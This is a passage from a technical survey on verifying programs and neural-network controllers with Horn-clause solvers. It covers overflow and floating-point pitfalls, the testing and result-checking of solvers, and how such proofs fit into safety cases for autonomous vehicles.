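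In the main experiment, networks with 270 ReLU units advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft in level flight, with a separate network for each previous piece of advice. Of the eight networks tested, the two for "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe, and each proof took less than half an hour. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check in step 4 because the straight segments alone gave false alarms. The other six networks are unsafe. Mosaic spent about four to five and a half hours on each, listing between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations. In one case, a network reverses earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

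The researchers excluded the advice "clear of conflict" from these results. When the other aircraft was not in level flight, a partial search found violations even for the two networks that had passed.

VerSAILLE doesn't use Horn clauses, but a CHC solver could take over the first part of its proof if the motion were divided into discrete steps and described in linear arithmetic. The solver would then search for the invariant itself, whereas VerSAILLE needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe. The envelope for the aircraft came from earlier research. With a CHC solver, the proof would no longer cover continuous motion, which differential dynamic logic handles and Horn clauses don't.

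The 270 units are few compared with the number in the previous section's image classifiers, but the proofs here cover the full range of inputs instead of tiny changes to one image. Teuber and colleagues say that the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are actually safe for unlimited time.

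## Does the proof hold for the code that runs?

The proofs so far use exact arithmetic, in which integers have no upper limit and real numbers can have infinitely many digits. A processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so its integers have a largest value and it can only approximate most fractions. A program proved safe in exact arithmetic can therefore be unsafe when it runs.

### Integers that wrap round

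A signed 32-bit integer lies between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647. When a sum or product exceeds the upper limit, most processors wrap round to the negative end of the range. This can't happen in the original braking program, because its guard only compares u with d, and d − v always stays between 0 and 100. But the guard for the vehicle with weak brakes contains a multiplication:

```
    if u < 0 or u(u + 1)/2 > d: u := 0
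```

Suppose the planner proposes a speed of 50,000 at a distance of 100. The true product is 2,500,050,000, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so the processor computes −1,794,917,296. Half of that is less than 100, so the guard accepts the proposal, and the vehicle then moves 49,900 units past the obstacle. The earlier proof about this guard is still correct for integers of unlimited size. The smallest positive proposal that triggers the bug is 46,341, so tests with sensible speeds would miss it. One repair is to reject any u greater than d before multiplying.

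### Bit-vector clauses

Clauses can describe wrapping exactly if their variables are bit vectors instead of unlimited integers. Bembenek and Murray (2026), in *Bit-Vector CHC Solving for Binary Analysis*, give an example with three-bit numbers, which run from −4 to 3. A block of code called foo assumes that x ≥ y, adds 1 to x and then asserts that x > y. The assertion becomes this goal:

```
Foo(x, y) ∧ x ≥ y ∧ x′ = x + 1 ∧ ¬(x′ > y)   →  false
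```

Over the integers, no values satisfy the constraint, so the assertion can't fail. With three bits, 3 + 1 gives −4, and the assertion fails for x = 3 whatever y is. The solver therefore has to show that the program never reaches the block with x = 3, for example by interpreting Foo as x < 3.

Bit-vector clauses have only finitely many possible states, so in principle a solver can always decide them. But three 32-bit variables have 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, so the solver has to generalise from a few states to many. This is harder when arithmetic wraps around on overflow. Over the integers, adding the same number to both sides of an inequality keeps it true. With signed three-bit integers, 2 ≤ 3 is true, but adding 1 to both sides gives 3 ≤ −4, which is false. A solver that reasons about individual bits instead can exclude bad states only in very small groups.

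Rappoport, Grumberg and Vizel (2026), in *Bit-Precise CHC Satisfiability Using Theory-Modular Reasoning*, show how severe the problem can be with a short program that starts with some x > 0:

```
a := 0;  b := 0
while a < x:  a := a + 1;  b := b − 1
assert (a xor b) < 0
```

The xor operation compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they differ. The first bit of a signed number gives its sign, so the result is negative exactly when a and b have opposite signs, as they always do when this loop ends. Yet within two hours, Spacer could prove this only for numbers of up to 9 bits. When the researchers encoded the bit operations as integer arithmetic, the proof worked only up to 3 bits.

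Rappoport and colleagues' own method, Mosaic (unrelated to the neural-network method of the same name in the previous section), sends the clauses for the loop, which contain only ordinary arithmetic, to an integer solver. That solver can prove that a is positive and b is negative at the end. The final check contains "xor", so it stays with a bit-vector solver, which needs only those two facts. Mosaic solved the problem instantly for numbers of up to 62 bits. They have so far tested a prototype on small programs that they chose to show its advantages.

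### From source code to binary

The processor runs a *binary*, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source code. The compiler may have a bug, or an attacker may have tampered with it. Even a correct compiler can change how a program behaves when a signed integer overflows, because the C standard leaves the result undefined and an optimising compiler may assume that overflow never happens. If the block foo were written in C with signed integers, the compiler could delete the assertion, since x + 1 > y follows from x ≥ y when nothing overflows.

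Bembenek and Murray therefore applied CHC solvers to the binaries themselves:

1. A disassembler recovers the instructions from a binary for ARM processors, and a second tool adds the exact meaning of each instruction, derived from a formal specification of the processor.
2. An analysis tool replaces memory accesses with variables where it can.
3. The researchers' own translator gives each block of code an unknown relation and turns its statements into bit-vector clauses.

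The researchers started with 1,469 C programs and kept the 983 that passed every step both without optimisation and at a common optimisation level, which gave 1,966 problems. The median program had 846 lines. With 15 minutes per problem, Eldarica and Spacer each settled about 54% of the problems, and together they settled 63%. For comparison, the researchers ran UAutomizer, the overall winner of a 2025 competition for program verifiers, on the source code.

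| Code | Solver | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | UAutomizer | 310 | 281 | 60.1% |
| Unoptimised binary | Eldarica and Spacer | 377 | 208 | 59.5% |
| Optimised binary | Eldarica and Spacer | 384 | 265 | 66.0% |

The percentages are close, but the tasks differed slightly. UAutomizer worked alone and also had to prove that no signed integer overflows. Overflow accounts for 136 of the 281 programs it found unsafe. In about 30 programs with such an overflow, the CHC solvers proved that the binary never reaches the error. In three others, optimisation changed the verdict, once from safe to unsafe and twice from unsafe to safe. A proof about one binary therefore may not apply after someone recompiles the program with different settings.

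The experiment is good evidence that CHC solvers can handle machine code, but only for a simple kind of program. The source programs avoid pointers and dynamic memory, and the researchers rejected any binary in which memory accesses remained after the second step. Real control software often needs pointers and dynamic memory. For example, the clauses for the mnav autopilot had to include the contents of memory.

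### Floating point and NaN

A *floating-point* number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With 32 bits, it is accurate to about seven decimal digits. The function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, shows how rounding can break a simple property. In exact arithmetic, increasing x never makes the result smaller. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a counterexample for 32-bit numbers:

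| x | 1 + x as computed | SoftSign as computed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

In the second row, the true sum is 16.00000286. Above 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, and the true sum lies exactly halfway between two of them. The processor rounds it up, which makes the denominator too large and the result too small.

Rounding alone does not break the guarded braking program. If 0 ≤ v ≤ d, the exact value of d − v is at least 0, and rounding never makes a nonnegative number negative. The guard then compares u with the rounded distance that the program stores, so the invariant 0 ≤ v ≤ d still holds.

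The program is unsafe for a different reason. Floating-point arithmetic includes a special value called *NaN*, for "not a number", which results from operations such as 0/0. A network can produce it if, for instance, a layer divides its inputs by their sum and they are all 0. Any test of whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to a number is false. If the planner returns NaN, the tests "u < 0" and "u > d" are both false, so the guard lets it through. The speed becomes NaN, and so does the distance after the next move. Stating the permitted range instead closes the hole:

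```
    if u < 0 or u > d: u := 0             NaN passes
    unless 0 ≤ u and u ≤ d: u := 0        NaN becomes 0
```

The two guards are equivalent for integers and real numbers, so a proof that uses those numbers holds for both and gives no reason to prefer either. The compiler can also undo the repair. The C compiler GCC has a "fast-math" option that lets it assume NaN never occurs, so it may treat the two guards as the same.

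A translator can make the same mistake with the requirement. The assertion d ≥ 0 correctly fails when d is NaN, because the comparison is false. But if the goal is written as "Inv(d, v) ∧ d − v < 0 → false", as it was for the real numbers, a floating-point solver would report the faulty program as safe, because d − v < 0 is also false when d − v is NaN. The correct translation negates the whole assertion, giving ¬(d − v ≥ 0).

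Another uncertainty comes from the standard library that supplies C programs with functions such as exp and tanh, which networks often use. The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, requires conforming versions of these functions to return the exact result, correctly rounded. But the C99 standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines. The order of additions can also change the output, because (a + b) + c can round differently from a + (b + c), and the usual file format for networks does not specify the order.

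### Testing verifiers on network code

The CHC competition has no floating-point track, so the best evidence on neural-network code comes from general program verifiers. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) collected 607 properties of such code in plain C and found that six leading verifiers gave many wrong answers. The benchmark's second version consists of the 912 tasks from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 450 safe and 462 unsafe.

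The answers are known in advance. For single functions, the researchers tried every possible 32-bit input. They designed other tasks to have a known answer. They also converted networks from VNN-COMP to C and reran the published violations. In 2 of 208 tasks, the violation did not reappear. For the 125 converted tasks listed as safe, they had to rely on network verifiers that use exact arithmetic, so a few of those answers could be wrong.

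Eight verifiers then had 15 minutes of processor time per task:

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Wrong proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

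On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and an incorrect one on 3%. PeSCo made the most serious errors, reporting ten unsafe programs as safe. Most of CBMC's false alarms come from library functions. CBMC often lets such a function return any number, sometimes within a range, which is an over-approximation like the planner in the braking program. It also raised false alarms on networks without library functions. Among the tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC gave the most correct verdicts. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, but they used the published version unchanged.

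The tools did much worse on larger tasks. The average tool gave a correct verdict on 42% of the single-layer tasks, but on less than 10% of the tasks in each group of whole networks. On the reinforcement-learning networks from VNN-COMP, which have two layers of 64 to 256 units, CBMC settled 80 of 296 tasks and the other tools settled none. Network verifiers can handle much larger networks, but their proofs don't account for rounding.

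None of the eight tools is built around Horn clauses. The closest is UAutomizer, whose engine also powers a CHC solver called Unihorn. The results therefore don't measure CHC solvers directly. But a CHC solver would have to handle the same rounding and library functions, and would also need to find invariants.

One remedy is to give the verifiers the code of the missing library functions. The researchers tried this with two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, on the 180 tasks that call such functions. With MUSL, CBMC and Pinaka lost almost all their false alarms and kept nearly all their correct verdicts. But ESBMC settled fewer tasks and gave three false alarms, UAutomizer settled none, and most of the new verdicts from CPAchecker and PeSCo were wrong. The library code defines what each function returns, but it also gives the verifier much more code to analyse.

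### Progress since 2023

The first version of the benchmark joined SV-COMP, a yearly competition for program verifiers, in time for the 2024 edition. Several teams corrected their tools before the competition, and the number of wrong verdicts fell sharply. The researchers also ran old and new versions of ESBMC on the 912 tasks:

| ESBMC version | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
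| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

ESBMC's high number of correct verdicts in 2023 came largely from a bug that made it report many programs as safe, whether they were or not. Nobody noticed the bug until the benchmark appeared. ESBMC has since become much more reliable, but it still settles few tasks, and the 2026 version settles fewer than the 2024 version.

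SV-COMP adopted the second version of the benchmark for 2026. It doesn't publish a separate score for the benchmark's tasks, so the nearest measure is the score in its floating-point category, which has 1,400 tasks. Tools earn 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported violation, and they lose 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). Tools in this category don't have to supply evidence for a proof, so a correct guess also earns points.

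According to SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026), ESBMC had the highest score, 1,009 out of a possible 2,371. CPAchecker scored 824 and UAutomizer 757. CBMC scored −785 and Pinaka −351, so false alarms or wrong proofs were still common, though neither tool had an active team that year. Among the verifiers based on Horn clauses, Thorn scored 0, and Hornix and Korn did not take part.

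### Proving that small errors are harmless

A proof can allow for errors of limited size and show that the system stays safe anyway, without following every rounding step. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) adds this approach to VerSAILLE, the method for proving neural network controllers safe for all time.

Their introductory example is a robot at a distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v, and it can only stand still or move towards the wall. With exact arithmetic, any v with v ≥ 0 and T·v ≤ p is safe. But if the actual speed can differ even slightly from v, no choice is safe when p is 0, because a robot that tries to stand still may creep forward. Braking earlier doesn't help, since the robot can creep forward again at every later step.

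The braking program has the same weakness. Rounding inside the planner is harmless, because it happens before the guard checks u. An error after the guard, such as an inaccurate motor, can push a vehicle that has stopped at the obstacle past it. The remedy is to let the vehicle back away. If the error e is never larger than some number m, the guard can leave a margin of m, and its fallback becomes −m instead of 0:

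```
Inv(d, v) ∧ d′ = d − v ∧ −m ≤ e ≤ m ∧
( (u + m ≤ d′ ∧ v′ = u + e) ∨ (u + m > d′ ∧ v′ = −m + e) )   →  Inv(d′, v′)
```

The condition v ≤ d is an inductive invariant for this version. It ensures that d′ is at least 0, and the new speed is at most d′ in both cases, whatever the error. A CHC solver for real arithmetic can check this, although Teuber and colleagues use a different logic. They describe the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent then chooses the error. The controller's rules are *robust* if they always permit an action that is safe against every error within the limit.

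For the robot, they analyse a controller that sets the speed to 9.5 − 100/(p + 10). At the wall this gives −0.5, so the robot backs away. If the sensor reads 0.25 when the robot is at the wall, the formula gives about −0.256, and the speed stays slightly negative even if the motor adds 0.25. They prove the controller safe for all errors of up to 0.25 in the sensor and in the speed, with T = 1 and distances from 0 to 100.

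A tool called Daisy then generates code whose rounding error stays within the proven limit. The code uses *fixed-point* numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. A uniform 32-bit version of the robot's controller has a rounding error of at most 0.0000054 and takes 68 processor cycles. If the rounding error is allowed to reach the full margin of 0.25, 17 bits are enough and the controller takes only 30 cycles, but that leaves no margin for an inaccurate motor.

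The method also exposed a problem in an earlier proof for a cruise controller. The proof had assumed that the car can always brake with exactly its maximum force, so even a tiny error invalidated it. The researchers revised the rules and proved the new ones robust. They then verified the network for that car, a version that chooses between three fixed accelerations, and the two aircraft networks that VerSAILLE had already proved safe with exact arithmetic:

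| Controller | Time with exact arithmetic | Time with errors allowed | Bits needed at uniform precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2 min | 9 min | 32 |
| Cruise control, three accelerations | 1 min | 1 min | 32 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 19 min | 27 min | 42 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 16 min | 19 min | 42 |

Allowing for errors added little to the verification time in three of the four cases. The networks have 256 or 270 units, and generating the code for each took another one and a half to two hours. The approach needs a set of control rules already proved safe and a reliable limit on the error. Such a limit can't cover NaN, so a floating-point version would also need a proof that NaN never occurs, or a guard that catches it.

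## Can the solver's answer be trusted?

A CHC solver is a large, complicated program and can have bugs. Suppose a solver wrongly returned "satisfiable" for the braking program with the faulty guard. The program's developers would take this as proof that it was safe, and the vehicle would pass the obstacle as soon as the planner proposed a speed of 100 twice in a row.

Kaindlstorfer, Isychev and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogation Testing of CHC Solvers*, rank solver errors by their consequences. Their testing tool, HornGator, found 21 bugs in five solvers. The table counts each bug once, under its most serious effect:

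| Correct answer | Solver's output | Consequence | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsat | sat | An unsafe program passes as safe | 8 |
| sat | unsat | Developers look for a bug that doesn't exist | 10 |
| sat | sat, with a wrong model | The verifier reports a false invariant | 3 |
| unsat | unsat, with a wrong derivation | The failing run is misleading | 0 |

For SMT solvers, the ranking is reversed, and a wrong "unsatisfiable" is worse than a wrong "satisfiable". A verifier usually uses an SMT solver to check whether any values violate a condition, so a wrong "unsatisfiable" hides a violation. Some testing tools therefore generate only satisfiable formulas, which cannot expose a wrong "satisfiable".

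### Testing solvers with their own answers

The obvious test is to compare several solvers' answers on the same clauses, but this isn't always possible because solvers support different theories and only one of them can solve some of the harder problems. When two solvers disagree, the comparison also doesn't show which one is wrong.

HornGator needs only one solver. It turns a problem that the solver has already answered into a new one whose answer follows from the first. For the braking program, it could do this in several ways:

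- The solver returns "satisfiable" with the model 0 ≤ v ≤ d. HornGator writes this condition in place of Inv(d, v) on the left of clause (2). The same model still works, so the answer must still be "satisfiable".
- With the faulty guard, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and a derivation that passes through Inv(0, 100). HornGator replaces clause (2) with the fact Inv(0, 100). The goal applies to that state directly, so the answer must still be "unsatisfiable".
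- HornGator puts both sets of clauses into one problem, after renaming the relations so that they don't interfere. The faulty guard makes the combined problem unsatisfiable.

HornGator stores the new problems with their answers, models and derivations, and can transform them again. If an answer contradicts the expected one, the solver has made a mistake, either now or earlier. The method misses mistakes that the solver makes consistently.

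One of these chains started from a competition task of almost 18,000 lines. After further reduction, partly by hand, four clauses remained:

```
x < y                     →  P(x, y)
P(x, 1)                   →  Q
Q ∧ P(x, 7) ∧ x > y       →  R(y)
R(3)                      →  false
```

Golem returned "satisfiable". A derivation of "false" takes only five steps:

1. Since 0 < 1, the first clause gives P(0, 1).
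2. The second clause, with x = 0, gives Q.
3. Since 4 < 7, the first clause also gives P(4, 7).
4. The third clause, with x = 4 and y = 3, gives R(3), because Q and P(4, 7) hold and 4 > 3.
5. The last clause gives "false".

The correct answer is therefore "unsatisfiable". Golem's developers quickly fixed the bug. In 20 repeat runs, HornGator found the bug only through transformations that use a derivation, such as dropping the clauses the derivation doesn't need.

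Golem gave another wrong "satisfiable" answer because its preprocessing code, which carried the comment "Fixme: This is hackish", mixed up variable names. One bug in Eldarica had probably been there since about 2010.

HornGator found seven bugs each in Eldarica and Spacer, five in Golem, and one each in Theta and Ultimate Tree Automizer. The last two are slower and support fewer theories, and HornGator kept running into the same unfixed bug, so their low counts aren't evidence that they are more reliable.

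Developers have fixed 18 of the 21 bugs, though three of the fixes are workarounds. In two of these, the solver now returns an error for clauses it can't handle, and in the third, Theta's developers switched off the faulty component. The bug counts don't show how often solvers give wrong answers on ordinary problems, because HornGator spent one to six months on each solver looking for unusual ones.

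An earlier tool, *HornFuzz* (Sukhanova and Sobol, 2023), tested Spacer with simpler changes that can't affect the answer, such as swapping two conditions in a clause, repeating one or adding a clause that never applies. According to Kaindlstorfer and colleagues, HornFuzz found 2 cases of a wrong "unsatisfiable" and 13 of a wrong model, but no wrong "satisfiable". At least four of the bugs HornGator later found in Spacer were already in the version HornFuzz tested.

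Kaindlstorfer and colleagues also gave HornFuzz the original tasks behind the five Spacer bugs that had been fixed, and it found none of the bugs within 72 hours. HornFuzz repeated conditions until a clause had more than a million of them, which exposed a bug that HornGator can't find, but Spacer's developers thought the bug unlikely to matter in practice. Five of the wrong models HornFuzz found came from unmodified competition tasks, so checking Spacer's models for those tasks would have caught them.

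### Checking a model

Testing can't show that a solver has no bugs. Proving the solver's code correct would take a lot of work, and the proof would need updating after every change. Checking each answer is much easier, because a model's correctness doesn't depend on how the solver found it.

To check the model 0 ≤ v ≤ d, a program substitutes it for Inv in each clause of the braking program. It then asks an SMT solver whether any values make the left side of the clause true and the right side false:

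```
(1)  d = 100 ∧ v = 0 ∧ ¬(0 ≤ v ≤ d)

(2)  0 ≤ v ≤ d ∧ d′ = d − v ∧
     ( (0 ≤ u ≤ d′ ∧ v′ = u) ∨ (¬(0 ≤ u ≤ d′) ∧ v′ = 0) ) ∧
     ¬(0 ≤ v′ ≤ d′)

(3)  0 ≤ v ≤ d ∧ d − v ≤ −1
```

No values satisfy any of these formulas, because 0 ≤ v ≤ d is an inductive invariant that rules out a failed assertion. The SMT solver should therefore return "unsatisfiable" for all three, which confirms the CHC solver's answer of "satisfiable". If the CHC solver had returned d ≥ 0 instead, the third formula would be satisfiable and the check would fail.

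If the SMT solver is correct, this check catches every wrong "satisfiable" answer, because unsatisfiable clauses have no model. For the four clauses above, Golem might have returned "x < y" for P, "true" for Q and "y ≠ 3" for R. The third clause then fails at x = 4 and y = 3. The check has to use the original clauses, since preprocessing may have introduced an error into the simplified ones.

*CHC Model Validation with Proof Guarantees* (Otoni, Blicha and colleagues, 2023) automated this check in a tool called ATHENA and tried it on 955 integer tasks from the 2022 competition, using five SMT solvers to check the models of three CHC solvers. None of the SMT solvers refuted a model from Golem. Z3 found violations in 3 of the 11,266 clauses it checked for Eldarica and in 837 of the 52,634 it checked for Spacer. A wrong model invalidates that proof of the program's safety, but the program may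 still be safe.

The SMT solver can be wrong too, so ATHENA has a second layer of checking. Some SMT solvers can write out a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, and a separate *proof checker* checks its steps. Most of these proofs passed, but 562 proofs from the SMT solver cvc5 contained incorrect steps. cvc5's answers may still be correct, since the fault may lie in how it writes proofs. Many of Z3's proofs were a single line asserting "false", so a checker would have to solve the problem again.

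Otoni and colleagues found nine bugs: four in CHC solvers, three in SMT solvers and two in proof checkers. Proof size is another problem, as the largest took up 699 megabytes.

### Replaying a derivation

Checking a derivation mostly means substituting numbers into clauses. For the braking program with the faulty guard, the checker also needs the planner's proposal at each step, because the states contain only the distance and the speed.

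A solver's answer is hard to check because solvers simplify clauses before they start and often don't record every step. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Horn Solving* (Otoni, Blicha and colleagues, 2025) has the solver write a rough outline of the proof while it works. A second step fills in the missing details, and an independent checker then examines the result. In experiments with one leading CHC solver, this added very little to the solving time, and the proofs remained a manageable size. A derivation with millions of steps may still be too long to write out, unless it uses certified shortcuts like those in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving*.

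PyCHC, a Python library for writing clauses and passing them to different solvers, combines both kinds of check. Its certification pipeline uses ATHENA's method for models and the 2025 method for derivations, according to the project's page at the University of Lugano (USI, *PyCHC*). In *PyCHC*, Becchi, Blicha and colleagues (2026) applied the pipeline to the answers of Eldarica, Golem and Spacer on competition tasks and found several issues across different versions of the solvers.

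### Model checking at the competition

The yearly solver competition first tried checking models in 2025. Ernst and colleagues report how many models from three CHC solvers each of three SMT solvers confirmed:

| CHC solver | Models | Confirmed by Princess | Confirmed by Z3 | Confirmed by cvc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldarica | 3,893 | 2,878 (74%) | 3,365 (86%) | 140 (4%) |
| Golem | 1,457 | 1,091 (75%) | 1,457 (100%) | 1,365 (94%) |
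| Theta | 653 | 563 (86%) | 615 (94%) | 641 (98%) |

Ernst and colleagues give the range as 36% to 100%, but 140 out of 3,893 is 3.6%, so their lower figure is probably missing a decimal point. They suspect a problem in the tool chain for that pair of solvers rather than thousands of wrong models. Z3 confirmed 86% of the same models.

An unconfirmed model may still be correct. The SMT solver refutes a model only if it finds values that violate a clause, but it can also fail to confirm one because it runs out of time, crashes or doesn't support something in the model. In the ATHENA experiment, for example, the SMT solver OpenSMT couldn't process about 90% of the clauses with Spacer's models for linear tasks, mostly because it doesn't support "for all" inside a formula. Solvers also write their models in slightly different formats, as CHC-COMP (2025) warned participants before the trial.

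A confirmation is also weaker evidence if the two solvers share code. Eldarica uses Princess as its SMT solver, and Spacer is part of Z3. If a bug in Princess leads Eldarica to a wrong model, the same bug could make Princess accept that model. Confirmation by Z3 or cvc5 would be better evidence for a model from Eldarica.

In 2026, model checking became a regular track. A "satisfiable" answer counts as correct in this track only if at least one SMT solver confirms the model (Bajczi and Britikov, 2026). Other "satisfiable" answers are listed as unconfirmed and get no credit, so solvers benefit from producing models that are easy to check. The rule doesn't cover derivations, which the 2025 organisers had postponed checking because they had no common format to propose.

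### What remains trusted

After a successful check, nobody has to trust the CHC solver, or a language model that guessed the invariant. But the check can still miss errors elsewhere:

| Still trusted | An error that the check would miss |
|---|---|
| SMT solver or proof checker | It accepts a model that violates a clause |
| Translator | The clauses describe the correct guard, but the code contains the faulty one |
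| Compiler | It removes the guard's protection against NaN |
| Specification | The assertion allows something that it should forbid |

A proof assistant can reduce the first risk. *Flex* (Khan, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2026) states the clauses as a theorem in the proof assistant Lean, whose core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The tool can take an invariant from Spacer or Eldarica, but it must then prove in Lean that the invariant satisfies the clauses. A bug in either solver can make this proof fail but can't produce a false theorem. People then have to trust Lean's kernel instead of an SMT solver.

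Flex can also find invariants itself, much as the Houdini algorithm does, but its candidate conditions can include functions that the programmer has defined in Lean. For example, in a Rust function that counts the bytes needed to store a text, Flex found the invariant that the running total equals the size of the characters read so far. A person proved the remaining fact, that the total never overflows a 32-bit integer. Flex proved 98% of the clause sets from type checkers automatically. However, Lean checks only the clauses it receives, so users must still trust the tool that translates Rust into clauses.

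Checking the result against the program itself can expose translation errors. If the solver reports a failing run, a developer can run the program with the inputs from the derivation and see whether the assertion fails. A proof of safety covers too many runs to check this way, but a verifier can translate the solver's model back into an invariant for the source code, which a separate tool then checks. Korn, a verifier for C based on Horn clauses, produces such evidence from its solver's output. For the 2026 competition for C verifiers, Beyer and Strejček count 229,118 pieces of evidence of this kind, examined with 16 checking tools. These checks still rely on the compiler being correct, unless the clauses come from the binary.

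The specification is the hardest to check, because there may be nothing more precise to compare it with. In the original braking program, the planner can propose a speed of 100 at a distance of 100. The guard accepts this speed, and the vehicle reaches the obstacle in a single pass at full speed. The assertion d ≥ 0 still holds, because the distance is 0. If the vehicle was supposed to stop short of the obstacle, the assertion should have been d ≥ 1, and the program is unsafe even though its model passes every check.

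## What does such a proof add to the case that a system is safe?

A proof about the braking program alone cannot justify putting a vehicle on the road. Whoever approves the vehicle also needs reasons to believe that its sensors, brakes and surroundings behave as the clauses describe. A *safety case* collects those reasons. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules use this approach and require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

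### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* in a safety case is a statement about the system, such as "the vehicle never passes the obstacle". *Evidence* can be a proof, a test result or an inspection record. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by way of smaller claims. For the vehicle with weak brakes, whose guard accepts a speed u only if u(u + 1)/2 ≤ d, part of the case might be:

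```
Claim: the vehicle never passes the obstacle
  Argument: the clauses rule this out, and they describe the real vehicle
    Claim A: the clauses are satisfiable
      Evidence: the invariant v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, with an independent check
    Claim B: the clauses match the code that runs
      Evidence: tests of the translator, or a proof about the binary
    Claim C: the clauses match the vehicle and the road
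      Evidence: measurements, tests, inspections, monitoring
```

The Horn-clause proof establishes only claim A. Claim C contains at least four assumptions. Suppose the vehicle is about to move at speed 13 with 100 units left. It needs 91 units to stop, so it has 9 to spare, and a modest failure of any one assumption uses up more than that:

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Distance needed | Distance available | Possible evidence |
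|---|---|---|---|---|
| The distance reading is right | The sensor reads 100 when the obstacle is 90 away | 91 | 90 | Calibration; tests in rain and darkness |
| The obstacle does not move | It approaches by 1 unit per pass | 104 | 100 | Traffic data; limits on where the vehicle may drive |
| The guard runs on every pass | The program misses a pass and holds its speed | 104 | 100 | Timing analysis; a timer that detects missed passes |
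| The brakes respond | The speed falls by 1 only every second pass | 182 | 100 | Brake tests; maintenance records |

Engineers can sometimes replace an assumption with a weaker one. If they can show that the sensor never reads more than 10 units too high, the guard can subtract 10 from each reading, and the same invariant still proves the program safe. At a reading of 100, this lowers the highest permitted speed from 13 to 12. But the figure of 10 has to come from measurements. Writing the clauses helps engineers find such assumptions, because every constraint that doesn't come from the code is one that someone has to justify.

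Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that few verification methods cover a whole system rather than just its network. They also say that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe. This condition is too strict for the braking program, which is safe with any planner. The claim about the obstacle therefore needs no evidence that the planner is good, although a claim that the vehicle reaches its destination would need it.

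### Testing and monitoring

Tests provide evidence for claim C because they use real brakes and sensors, but they need an enormous number of runs to rule out rare failures. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers in the United States. A software update can make earlier miles less relevant. Engineers can rerun a proof after each update, but it would not reveal that a brake pad wears out faster in winter.

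*Run-time monitoring* checks assumptions while the vehicle drives. For example, after a command for full braking, a monitor can check that the speed has fallen by at least 1, and switch to a second brake if it hasn't. The vehicle may travel v units without slowing during the pass before the switch, so the guard has to allow v more units. At a distance of 100, speed 12 is still acceptable because it needs 78 + 12 = 90 units, but speed 13 needs 104. The monitor is ordinary code, so Horn clauses can encode it too. The proof then relies on the second brake working whenever the first one fails.

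A monitor can miss failures that leave the data it checks looking normal. If a sensor always reads 10 units too high, its readings still fall by v on each pass, so comparing them with the speed reveals no error. Detecting this error takes a different sensor or another independent measurement.

The UN rules combine virtual, track and real-world testing with a safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring. A manufacturer could therefore offer a Horn-clause proof as one piece of evidence among many.

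### Requirements that nobody can write down

"Never exceed the free distance" is easy to write as a formula, u ≤ d. "Recognise every pedestrian" would have to look something like this:

```
for every image x:   x shows a pedestrian   →   network(x) = "pedestrian"
```

The part after the arrow is precise, but there is no accepted definition of "x shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Labels determine this only for the photographs that have been labelled. A second network could supply the definition, but its mistakes would become part of the requirement.

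Khlaaf and Ryan reach a similar conclusion in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York. They consider formal verification promising for networks whose task engineers can specify mathematically, but not for the perception systems of autonomous vehicles.

They also doubt the usual substitute, proving that small changes to a given image leave the label unchanged. The size of a "small" change is arbitrary, and nobody can list all the images a vehicle will meet. A network that labels every image "no pedestrian" would pass such a test. The guidance, now several years old, calls research on verifying learned components "in its infancy". Network verifiers have improved greatly since then, but they still don't supply the missing formula.

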